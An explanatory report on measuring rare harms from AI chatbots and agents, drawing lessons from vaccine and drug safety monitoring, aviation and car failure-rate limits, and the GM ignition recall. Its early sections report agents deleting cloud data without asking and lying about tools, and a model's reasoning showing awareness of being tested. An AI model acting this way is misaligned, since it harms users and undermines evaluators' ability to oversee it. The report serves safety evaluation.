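OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a forecast of only 8.6 in 100,000 for the next model. But OpenAI expected the two models to produce disallowed content about equally often on average, so much of the drop may come from changes in measurement. The company had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. This weakens the method's main appeal, that anyone can later check whether the forecasts were right.

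For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. If the simulated environment halves every rate, it halves the rates for both models, so the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. It also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations to check the environment, and found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

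Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use other services. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another model make up the tools' responses, and gives it aids such as a copy of the code as it was at the time. In one experiment, a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, so it would be wrong 50% of the time if it couldn't tell them apart. It was wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them.

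OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this to 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. "Severe" means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra's rate is about 1 task in 1,600. At that rate, 35 million tasks a day would produce about 22,000 severe cases. However, OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks are not a direct guide to public use.

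Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra still had an advantage over Sol when tasks where either model showed this awareness were left out, but the models' written reasoning may not always reveal it.

### Checking a company from outside

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by users in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with three newer models and compared how often the models misbehaved with how often they did so in real ChatGPT use. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. Replaying public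 conversations also identified correctly, 64% of the time, which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a longer analysis with five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. So if a company reported a rate of 10 per 100,000 and an outsider estimated 50, the difference would be a good reason to ask questions but weak evidence that the company was wrong. An estimate of 1,000 would be much stronger evidence.

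Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, but hiding it from the grader only increased the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The age and type of the conversations were a bigger problem. In six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest, though a few extreme misses could dominate that average. Two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so little of it resembles a long agent task.

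Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Their ranking almost exactly matched the one from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, for the 11 models that also appeared in Petri's published results. The judge was an OpenAI model and might have scored other OpenAI models too leniently. More importantly, only OpenAI could check the estimates against real use, and it did so only for its own models. Outsiders can't know how far to trust WildChat estimates of other companies' rates until those companies publish the same comparison.

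### Which harms the method can see

The simulation works best for misbehaviour that is fairly common in ordinary chats and that a grader can recognise in one reply. For example, the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, though the later forecast of its rate was poor.

For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues calculated a detection limit of 0.00286%, or about 1 reply in 35,000. They assumed that the audit would detect any new behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. To be confident of getting ten, they set the limit at the rate that would produce 20 on average in a sample of 700,000 replies. At the estimated 4.4 billion ChatGPT messages a day, a new behaviour could occur about 126,000 times daily and stay below the limit.

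This limit applies only to the search of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release. The simulations before release each drew on only about 200,000 conversations, so by the same standard their limit would be 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 cases per billion messages. OpenAI gives a lower limit of 1 in 200,000 for measuring behaviours it already knows about, but a simulation of that size has a 37% chance of containing no cases of a behaviour that rare.

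| True rate | Average cases in 200,000 simulated replies | Chance of at least one | Cases per billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | practically certain | 100,000 |
| 1 in 35,000 | 5.7 | 99.7% | 28,600 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 63% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 2% | 100 |

The imaginary chatbot that injures 100 people a day would almost certainly pass. A developer would have to simulate 200 million of its replies to expect to see 20 injuries. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, much as in importance sampling. Otherwise, only monitoring after release will reveal harms this rare.

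A larger sample would not correct for the conversations that OpenAI leaves out. The ChatGPT study excluded people who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, as well as Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the programming agent Codex and other companies' software. People may well use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive subjects. If the excluded conversations made up 20% of the total and failed ten times as often as the rest, the true average failure rate would be 2.8 times the rate in the sample.

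Slow harms are also hard to see because the simulation replaces only one reply. Suppose a new model would slightly encourage a user's delusion in each of 200 replies. In the simulation, the old model has written all the earlier replies, and the new model's one reply may look harmless. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve its estimates. But those were estimates of how often bad replies occur, and a few extra turns would not reproduce weeks of conversation.

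Past conversations also can't show what people will ask for once a model can do something new. If the old model was poor at finding security flaws, few criminals will have bothered to ask it to find any. They may start asking when a better model comes out, but the sample of past conversations will contain hardly any requests of that kind.

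## How does medicine find side effects too rare for drug trials?

Medicine finds most rare side effects only after a drug goes on sale. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report possible cases, and researchers check the suspicious ones against large sets of health records. This is the core of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects. Like drug trials, AI developers' tests include too few cases to reveal rare harms, and some researchers want developers to copy this system.

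### Why approval trials miss rare harms

Regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in the 1990s on how many people should take a new drug before approval. Their guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), covers long-term drugs for conditions that are not life-threatening. The regulators expect about 1,500 patients in all to take such a drug, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three. The regulators do not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

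Drug labels sort side effects into five standard frequency classes. Here is how many people a side effect in each class would affect in a trial of 1,500 people and among 10 million users.

| Class | Share of users affected | Cases in the trial | Cases among 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 150 or more | 1 million or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 15 to 150 | 100,000 to 1 million |
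| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1.5 to 15 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.15 to 1.5 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Very rare | below 1 in 10,000 | below 0.15 | below 1,000 |

A trial of 1,500 people has only a 14% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 user in 10,000. A single case would prove little, because people also fall ill without the drug. The imaginary chatbot, which injures 1 user in 2,740 each year, would fall in the "rare" class.

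The guideline calls for more patients when there is a specific worry, or when healthy people will take the drug for a modest benefit. New vaccines are typically tested on 5,000 to 10,000 people, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), but that was still too few to identify RotaShield's rare side effect.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea, and nearly every child in the world catches it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved RotaShield, the first American vaccine against it, on August 31, 1998. In 27 trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants who received a placebo. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but the difference was far from statistically significant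 (p > 0.45), according to the National Academies. The label listed the blockage as a possible side effect, and government advisers asked for monitoring after launch.

Reports went to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Between December 1998 and early June 1999, VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. It had received four after other vaccines over the previous eight years.

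By July 7 there were 15 reports. Eight of the infants had needed surgery to free the bowel, and one of them lost 18 centimetres of it, but all recovered. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* compared the reports with what chance alone would produce. Doctors had given an estimated 1.5 million doses, and in New York about 51 infants in 100,000 went to hospital with the condition each year before the vaccine existed. The expected number in the week after a dose was therefore

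1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15

Of the infants vaccinated before June, 11 were reported to have fallen ill within a week of a dose, slightly fewer than the 15 expected from coincidence. The CDC was still worried, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. Researchers later estimated that VAERS had received reports of 47% of the cases. At that rate, 11 reports would represent about 23 cases, well above the expected 15.

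Two small early studies also suggested that the vaccine raised the risk. Among infants in a Californian health plan, the risk in the week after a dose was 5.7 times normal, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. On July 16, 1999, the CDC advised doctors to postpone the vaccine without waiting for proof. Postponing would do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive before then.

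The better data confirmed the link. A study of 429 infants with the blockage and 1,763 without it found that the risk was 37 times normal three to seven days after the first dose. A second study, of 463,277 children in health plans, found that it was 30 times normal. *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) reports an expert panel's consensus of about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants (range 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000). In October 1999 the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation of RotaShield, and its manufacturer, Wyeth, took it off the market.

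Some researchers disputed the figure because, when they looked at total hospital admissions instead of following individual infants, they found little or no increase while the vaccine was in use. They suggested that RotaShield might only have brought forward blockages that would have happened anyway, in which case the net harm would be much smaller than the gross harm. The panel called the idea intriguing but unproven. The health-plan data count against it. If the vaccine had merely moved cases forward, vaccinated infants should later have had fewer blockages than usual, but after three weeks their risk was about the same as other infants'.

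### Did the withdrawal cost lives?

According to the CDC, rotavirus caused 20 to 40 deaths and more than 50,000 hospital stays a year in the United States. If all of the roughly 4 million babies born each year had received RotaShield, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would have meant 400 extra blockages. Peter and Myers put the death rate from the condition at 0.3% in developed countries, so about one of those infants would have died. In trials, the vaccine prevented 61% to 91% of severe rotavirus diarrhoea, so it might have saved 12 to 36 lives a year. By a simple count, then, the vaccine seems to prevent more deaths than it causes, even in the United States.

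CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* explains that the blockage was serious, and that doctors believed they could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus with oral rehydration, a drink of water, sugar and salts. The decision rested on these reasons rather than on a count of deaths. The argument is reasonable where every family can reach a hospital, but much weaker elsewhere.

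Rotavirus killed about 440,000 children a year worldwide, or 1 child in 293 before the age of five, and 82% of the deaths were in the poorest countries, according to *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children* (Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues, 2003). At that average risk, about 3,400 of every million children would die, and a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 1,700 lives. The vaccine would also cause about 100 blockages. Even at 54%, the highest death rate that Peter and Myers give for developing countries, the blockages would kill 54 children, so the vaccine would save about 30 children for each one it killed.

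On these grounds, Bhan and Green (2011) argue in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* that withdrawing RotaShield was prudent in the United States, but that failing to test and use it in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths. It is hard to dispute that using it there would have saved lives, but "millions" is less certain. If the vaccine had reached half the world's children immediately and prevented half their rotavirus deaths, it would have saved about 1.1 million lives in ten years. Rollout would probably have been slower. The next vaccines went on sale in 2006, and Bhan and Green note that no low-income country had added one to its national programme by July 2011. The high price of the vaccines was an obstacle, as well as safety.

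### Trials of 60,000 infants

Merck and GlaxoSmithKline were already developing rival vaccines, and after RotaShield they had to show that theirs did not block the bowel. Merck planned a trial of at least 60,000 infants for RotaTeq, and an FDA advisory committee approved the design. GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix on 63,225 infants in Latin America and Finland. According to Kou's *Statistical Review and Evaluation* (2008), the FDA had no say in GlaxoSmithKline's plan. The agency therefore did not strictly require the Rotarix trial, though nobody could have sold a new rotavirus vaccine in America without such evidence.

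Size alone would not have made Merck's trial sensitive enough, so its designers used the fact that RotaShield's blockages clustered in the first week after a dose. Among 30,000 vaccinated infants, chance would produce only about one case in the week after any of the three doses, so a handful would stand out. An independent board learned of each confirmed case as it occurred and could stop the trial if the vaccinated infants had too many. Heyse and colleagues, who worked on the trial, calculate that this design would have had at least an 85% chance of stopping a trial of RotaShield. It would also have stopped a trial of a safe vaccine 6% of the time.

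*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports on a trial of 68,038 infants. Within 42 days of a dose, there were six bowel blockages among the vaccinated infants and five among the rest. The relative risk was 1.6, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so one of the largest vaccine trials ever conducted before approval couldn't rule out a sixfold increase in risk.

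GlaxoSmithKline assumed that 3 infants in 100,000 would develop a blockage in the weeks after a placebo dose, and it designed its trial to exclude an added risk above 2 in 10,000. Partway through, the overall rate turned out to be about ten times the assumed rate. With so many background cases, even a harmless vaccine might have failed the test, so the company relaxed the limit to 6 in 10,000 while it still did not know which infants had received the vaccine. Kou, the FDA reviewer, accepted the change but preferred to judge the vaccine by relative risk, arguing that an absolute difference of a few cases in 10,000 looks negligible even though vaccines may go to "many millions of healthy individuals".

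*The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that after launch, several countries did find 1 to 6 extra cases of blockage per 100,000 infants in the week after the first dose. At that rate, there would be between 0.3 and 2 extra cases among the 34,035 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial. This time regulators kept the vaccines. Rotarix caused a blockage in about 1 in 51,000 infants in Mexico and 1 in 68,000 in Brazil, while preventing 80,000 hospital stays and 1,300 deaths in the two countries.

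### Rofecoxib and the common heart attack

RotaShield's side effect was unusual enough for doctors to notice. Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which were harder to connect to the drug because they are already common among older people with arthritis.

A large trial published in 2000 found about five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib as with naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the gap could mean that rofecoxib was dangerous or that naproxen protected the heart. Merck, the maker of rofecoxib, argued that naproxen was protective. When other researchers pooled the drug's trials, all sponsored by Merck, they counted 52 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 12 among the controls, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*. Because the groups differed in size, these counts don't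 give the relative risk directly. It ranged from 1.04 to 2.93, depending on what the controls took. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial against placebo found roughly twice the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

No family doctor could have detected rofecoxib's heart risk from their own patients. In the pooled trials, the typical control group had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. If rofecoxib doubled that rate, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see one extra heart attack about every 14 years, and it would look like any other. Over ten million patient-years of use, the drug would cause 14,500 extra heart attacks.

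The true total is still uncertain because nobody knew the baseline rate or the relative risk well. The extra cases equal patient-years × baseline rate × (relative risk − 1). Among 1.4 million Californians who had taken painkillers of this general type, there were about 3.5 serious heart cases per 1,000 people a year, more than twice the trial rate (though that count included sudden deaths). Rofecoxib users in this group had a relative risk of 1.34 compared with people who had stopped taking such drugs. Here are the extra cases in 10 million patient-years for each combination of baseline rate and relative risk.

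| Baseline rate per 1,000 | Relative risk 1.34 | Relative risk 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 4,900 | 14,500 |
| 3.5 | 11,900 | 35,000 |

The range is already sevenfold without accounting for sampling error. The confidence interval for the 1.34 ran from 0.98 to 1.82, which covers anything from no extra cases to more than twice the number in the middle column. Only 68 of the 8,143 Californians with serious heart disease were taking rofecoxib at the time, so even a database of 1.4 million people provided little information about one drug.

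David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, first estimated about 28,000 extra cases nationwide. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he gave the Senate a range of 88,000 to 138,000, based on the higher relative risks in Merck's own trials. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) reported a figure from the same hearing of up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. The evidence for including strokes in that total is weak, because the pooled trials found almost no increase in them (a relative risk of 1.02).

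Graham asked the senators to imagine 500 to 900 airliners falling from the sky, or two to four a week for five years. He acknowledged that heart attacks kill a much smaller share of their victims than plane crashes do. But the harm from rofecoxib went on for so long because its victims were spread across thousands of hospitals, instead of being in one place on one day like the 150 victims of a crash.

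### From reports to a signal

A reporting system receives many reports of illnesses that have nothing to do with the drug. Analysts look for combinations of drug and illness that turn up more often than expected, a method called disproportionality analysis. The simplest version is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which needs only four counts. These are made up:

| | Reports of bowel blockage | Reports of anything else | Total |
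|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other vaccines | c = 2,000 | d = 498,000 | 500,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 2% / 0.4% = 5

Blockages make up five times as large a share of the reports for the new vaccine as for the other vaccines, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. A common rule of thumb treats a PRR of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

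A PRR of 5 doesn't mean that the vaccine multiplies the risk by five. The table doesn't show how many infants were vaccinated, so the PRR would be the same for 10,000 infants or 10 million. It can also change when the risk of a blockage doesn't. If the new vaccine caused 1,000 extra reports of harmless rashes, blockages would fall to 1% of its reports and the PRR to 2.5. If a news story prompted doctors to report twice as many blockages, the PRR would rise to about 9.8.

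The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would probably have missed rofecoxib's heart attack risk. Suppose heart attacks normally make up 2% of the reports for painkillers, and a new drug raises their number by half. In 1,000 reports, 20 heart attacks become 30, and the PRR is only about 1.5. Doctors may also not report a heart attack in a 70-year-old, because it doesn't look like a side effect.

Under-reporting makes any count from such a system too low by an unknown factor. The 47% for RotaShield was probably higher than usual, since the label had asked doctors to watch for the blockage. The number of people exposed can be just as uncertain. The CDC first used an estimate of 1.5 million RotaShield doses, but later estimates were closer to 1 million, which would cut the expected number of chance cases from 15 to 10. A team studying hospital admissions first put the risk at between 1 in 66,000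 and 1 in 302,000. After the team added more states and adopted a much lower estimate of how many infants had been vaccinated, its figure became 1 in 13,500 to 1 in 31,500.

A signal is therefore a reason to start a proper study. A cohort study takes a group whose members are all known, such as everyone in a health plan, and compares those who took the drug with those who did not. In the RotaShield cohort, 56,253 of the 463,277 children had been vaccinated, so researchers could calculate the actual rate of blockages in both groups. They still had to read the medical charts to find that only 60% of the 67 blockages in the computer records were genuine.

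### Would this work for AI?

AI companies start with better data than the CDC had. OpenAI can count how many messages ChatGPT answered last week and how many accounts sent them. It can also search the conversations, as Anthropic's researchers did with 1.5 million of Claude's. And it can replay an old conversation with a different model, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same infant a different vaccine.

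AI companies could also run trials too large for medicine to afford, by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase in suicides, a trial would need about 71 million people in each group for a year. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but OpenAI doesn't know which of them have died. And if OpenAI suspected that one version was more dangerous, it could hardly justify giving that version to 71 million people for a year.

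The main weakness of the logs is that they end when the user closes the app. A chat may contain signs of a delusion, but a later hospital admission, divorce or loss of savings is recorded elsewhere. Vanderbilt's and Denmark's psychiatric records document the illness but seldom include the conversations.

Timing also helps less with chatbots than it did with RotaShield. Investigators could compare the week after a dose with other weeks, and their strongest clue was a cluster of cases on days three to seven. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has no weeks without exposure to use for comparison. Many users would also develop psychosis even if chatbots had no effect. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, which would be about 320,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, so even a thousand reports of users becoming psychotic would be weak evidence by themselves.

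A medicine also stays the same for years while evidence about it builds up. The CDC suspended RotaShield ten and a half months after its approval, and the problem with rofecoxib took five years to settle. ChatGPT, by contrast, went through four main models between August 2025 and March 2026. By the time a cohort study of one model was finished, hardly anyone would still be using that model, and a patient's notes are likely to say "ChatGPT" without the version. These problems are smaller if successive models share the flaw. Frequent changes also have one advantage, because a sudden rise in harm just after an update would be a clue, as RotaShield's dosing dates were.

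Diagnosis is a harder problem for AI harms because "AI psychosis" and emotional dependence on a chatbot have no agreed definitions. Two hospitals could report very different numbers of cases from identical patients. By comparison, an X-ray shows whether a bowel is blocked, and a standard definition of intussusception, a type of bowel blockage, identified 96% of true cases in an Australian study and excluded 99% of patients without it.

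AI has no established counterpart to VAERS, where any doctor or parent can report a suspected harm to a body that doesn't sell the product. Some AI laws require companies to report serious incidents, but those reports come from the seller. Companies also collect feedback from users, but people who don't know they have been harmed won't report it.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

In 2021, Peter Embí, a medical informatics researcher, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for evaluating and monitoring algorithms in health care so that hospitals can understand and prevent their adverse effects. He was mainly concerned with software such as programs that predict which patients will deteriorate. Such a program may work well when a hospital installs it and then get worse as patients or treatments change, or it may work less well for some groups from the start. In 2025, Embí and colleagues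 at Vanderbilt described the design of a system for monitoring the hospital's own algorithms.

AI use is easiest to link to patient outcomes in a hospital, whose records show which patients the algorithm assessed and what happened to them. A public chatbot's maker has records only of its use. Morrin and colleagues propose linking chatbot use to outcomes by asking patients to donate their chat logs, and researchers at UCSF and Stanford have begun to do so. This approach would be closer to a cohort study than anything now available for chatbots, but volunteers may differ from other patients. Those with the most paranoid delusions seem especially unlikely to share their private conversations.

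*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) borrows from software security instead of medicine. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for outside researchers who find them, and a way to send each report to every developer whose system may have the same flaw. These measures would help with failures that someone can reproduce, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, but would do little for a harm like rofecoxib's, where no single case shows that anything went wrong.

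In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's adverse event reports for about 950 devices that use AI or machine learning. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether the devices were safe. The system is suited to devices that break, but an algorithm can work as designed and still give worse advice about patients unlike those in its training data.

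Privacy is the most obvious objection to extending such monitoring to chatbots. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and a database that linked those conversations to hospital records would be dangerous if it leaked. Researchers could reduce the risk by keeping the records where they are and sharing only counts, but somebody would still have to match chatbot accounts to patients.

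Leaving the work to the companies would avoid some of that but would create a conflict of interest. Merck had sponsored all the pooled trials of rofecoxib, and when one of them suggested the drug was harmful, Merck preferred the explanation that cleared it. An AI company that found more signs of psychosis among its heaviest users could say, perhaps correctly, that ill people use chatbots more. Outsiders would need access to the data to check that explanation.

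A monitoring body would also need to count benefits, which no reporting system records. Nobody files a report when a vaccine prevents a case of diarrhoea or a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor in time. The imaginary medical chatbot that harmed 2,000 people and saved 5,000 would generate up to 2,000 complaints and very few reports from people it saved, and a regulator who saw only the complaints might well withdraw it.

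## How do makers of aircraft, cars and consumer goods set acceptable failure rates?

Aviation regulators set a limit in advance that a failure that would destroy an airliner may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They reached this limit by taking a tolerable accident rate for the whole aircraft and dividing it among the things that could go wrong. Carmakers have limits on how often electronic hardware may fail per hour of operation. Consumer law mostly leaves authorities to judge how likely an injury is, how bad it would be and how many people own the product.

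### One in a billion

The limit dates from the certification of Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration. British regulators reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Severe accidents happen about once in a million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them are due to the aircraft's own systems, such as its hydraulics or electrics. That is one in 10 million hours.
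3. A new aircraft should do no worse, so all its system failures together may cause one severe accident in 10 million hours.
4. An aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that could cause such an accident. An equal share for each is one in a billion hours.

In one line, 10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

These inputs are rough. In an older version of the guidance, the Joint Aviation Authorities' *System Design and Analysis*, European regulators acknowledge that they assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily". Without some such number, engineers couldn't tell whether a design met the overall target until they had analysed every system on the aircraft. But if an airliner had 300 such conditions, each at the maximum allowed probability, it would have three times the intended accident rate. The first input is also only the crash rate at the time, which doesn't show how many crashes passengers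 ought to accept.

Less severe failures may happen more often. The table gives the upper limits for one failure condition and the number of events they would allow in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years (90 million hours in total).

| Severity | Example of the effect | Limit per flight hour | Events in 90 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 |
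| Major | Passengers in distress, possibly injured | 1 in 100,000 | 900 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | 9 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 0.09 |

A maker could understate a risk by choosing a convenient unit. Suppose a failure matters only during landing and has a 1 in 100 million chance of happening on each flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, it would seem to meet the limit of one in a billion per hour. The FAA tells makers to treat it as 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit.

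### What happens when the fleet grows

The British regulators started by limiting the total rate of crashes per flight hour, not the number of crashes per year. If people fly more and the limit stays fixed, the number of crashes it permits rises in proportion.

| Aircraft in service | Flight hours a year | Permitted accidents a year from system failures | Limit per condition that would hold the total at 0.3 |
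|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 million | 0.3 | 1 in a billion |
| 5,000 | 15 million | 1.5 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 3 | 1 in 10 billion |

The FAA has kept the Concorde numbers. It explains that they are not targets for the accident rate, and that the safety aircraft achieve in service is still acceptable. This is a fair defence, because fatal airline crashes have become rarer since the 1970s even though people fly far more, so aircraft must be doing much better than the old accident rate. But a fixed limit doesn't explain why the total stayed down. Engines, training and navigation improved, and investigators studied each crash so that airlines and makers could prevent similar ones.

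The FAA also defines the limit in words, and that definition accounts for fleet size. A catastrophic failure condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it "during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type". In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a condition exactly at the numerical limit has a 9% chance of ever happening, which arguably fits the definition. In a fleet of 10,000 the chance is 59%, so a design could meet the numerical limit but not the definition in words.

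Even the definition applies to one condition and one type of aircraft at a time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, nine catastrophic accidents would be expected over the lifetime of the fleet of 1,000, though each condition by itself would probably never occur. The FAA approves each type separately, so the accidents the limit permits also add up across types.

### How makers show that a failure is that rare

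No aircraft maker could demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion flight hours by flying its aircraft. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

Engineers calculate an aircraft system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two independent pumps has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of pump failures come from contaminated fluid that stops both pumps, the failures are no longer independent, and the aircraft will lose both pumps once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often. The FAA therefore expects makers to look for common-cause failures, in which a fire, a burst tyre or a maintenance error could disable several systems together.

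The FAA has other rules because it doesn't fully trust such calculations. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the maker says it is, apart from a few narrow exceptions. If a hidden fault would leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster, the chance of that fault must also be no more than 1 in 1,000. In one of the FAA's examples, a part can fail unnoticed until an inspection 1,000 hours later, by which time there is a 0.4% chance that it has failed. A second part has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a flight. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion, but the design still breaks the rules because 0.4% is above the limit for a hidden fault.

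Aviation regulators do not use the calculation for software. The Joint Aviation Authorities explain that nobody can feasibly assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a program after testing. Makers must instead follow strict procedures for writing and checking the code, which become stricter as the possible consequences get worse.

### Hardware limits for cars

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, has four levels of strictness, from A to D. A system's level depends on how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen and how well the driver could cope. Texas Instruments (2020), which makes chips for cars, lists the limits on dangerous hardware failures for levels B to D.

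The limits are in FIT, or failures in a billion hours. Each is an average over the working life of the system, as *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains. A typical car runs for about 9,500 hours in its life, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, so the limits work out as follows for one safety function:

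| Level | Limit per billion hours | Chance in one car's life | Failures in a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 100 | 1 in 1,050 | 950 |
| D | 10 | 1 in 10,500 | 95 |

Levels B and C have the same limit but differ in how well the design must cope with faults. At level B, at least 90% of the hardware's failure rate must come from faults that the system catches or that can't cause the danger on their own. The figure is 97% at level C and 99% at level D.

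The strictest hardware limit for cars is ten times looser per hour than the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. The gap in total failures is much larger because a million cars run for 9.5 billion hours, about 100 times as long as the imaginary fleet of aircraft. The limits would allow 95 failures in the cars and 0.09 in the aircraft. This doesn't show that the limit for cars is too loose, because a failed part in a car endangers fewer people and the driver can often stop safely. But the limit is the same whether a manufacturer sells 10,000 cars or 10 million, so it doesn't control the total number of failures.

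These limits also cover only random failures, such as a chip that burns out. Model Engineering Solutions' *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* distinguishes them from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and which a maker can eliminate only by changing how the product is designed, built or operated. A systematic fault may be in every car, and a table of failure rates for parts does not show it.

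### The General Motors ignition switch

In early 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled 2.6 million small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, because the ignition key turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries.

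That is about one death for every 21,000 cars. GM had known for years that something was wrong. In 2002, one of its engineers approved the switch even though it turned more easily than the company's specification allowed, and drivers soon complained that their engines had cut out. GM didn't recall the cars until more than a decade later.

According to the inquiry that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas, GM's staff missed the pattern partly because they wrongly treated a stalled engine as an inconvenience, since the driver could still steer and brake with some effort. They did not realise that the turn of the key that stalled the engine also disabled the airbags. Others at the company were investigating why airbags had failed to inflate, but for years they did not connect the two problems.

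The cause became even harder to find in 2006, when the same engineer approved a stiffer switch but kept the old part number. Investigators later noticed that airbags failed much less often in newer cars but couldn't explain why, because the records showed the same switch in old and new cars. In 2013 an engineer working for a dead driver's family found the difference by taking old and new switches apart.

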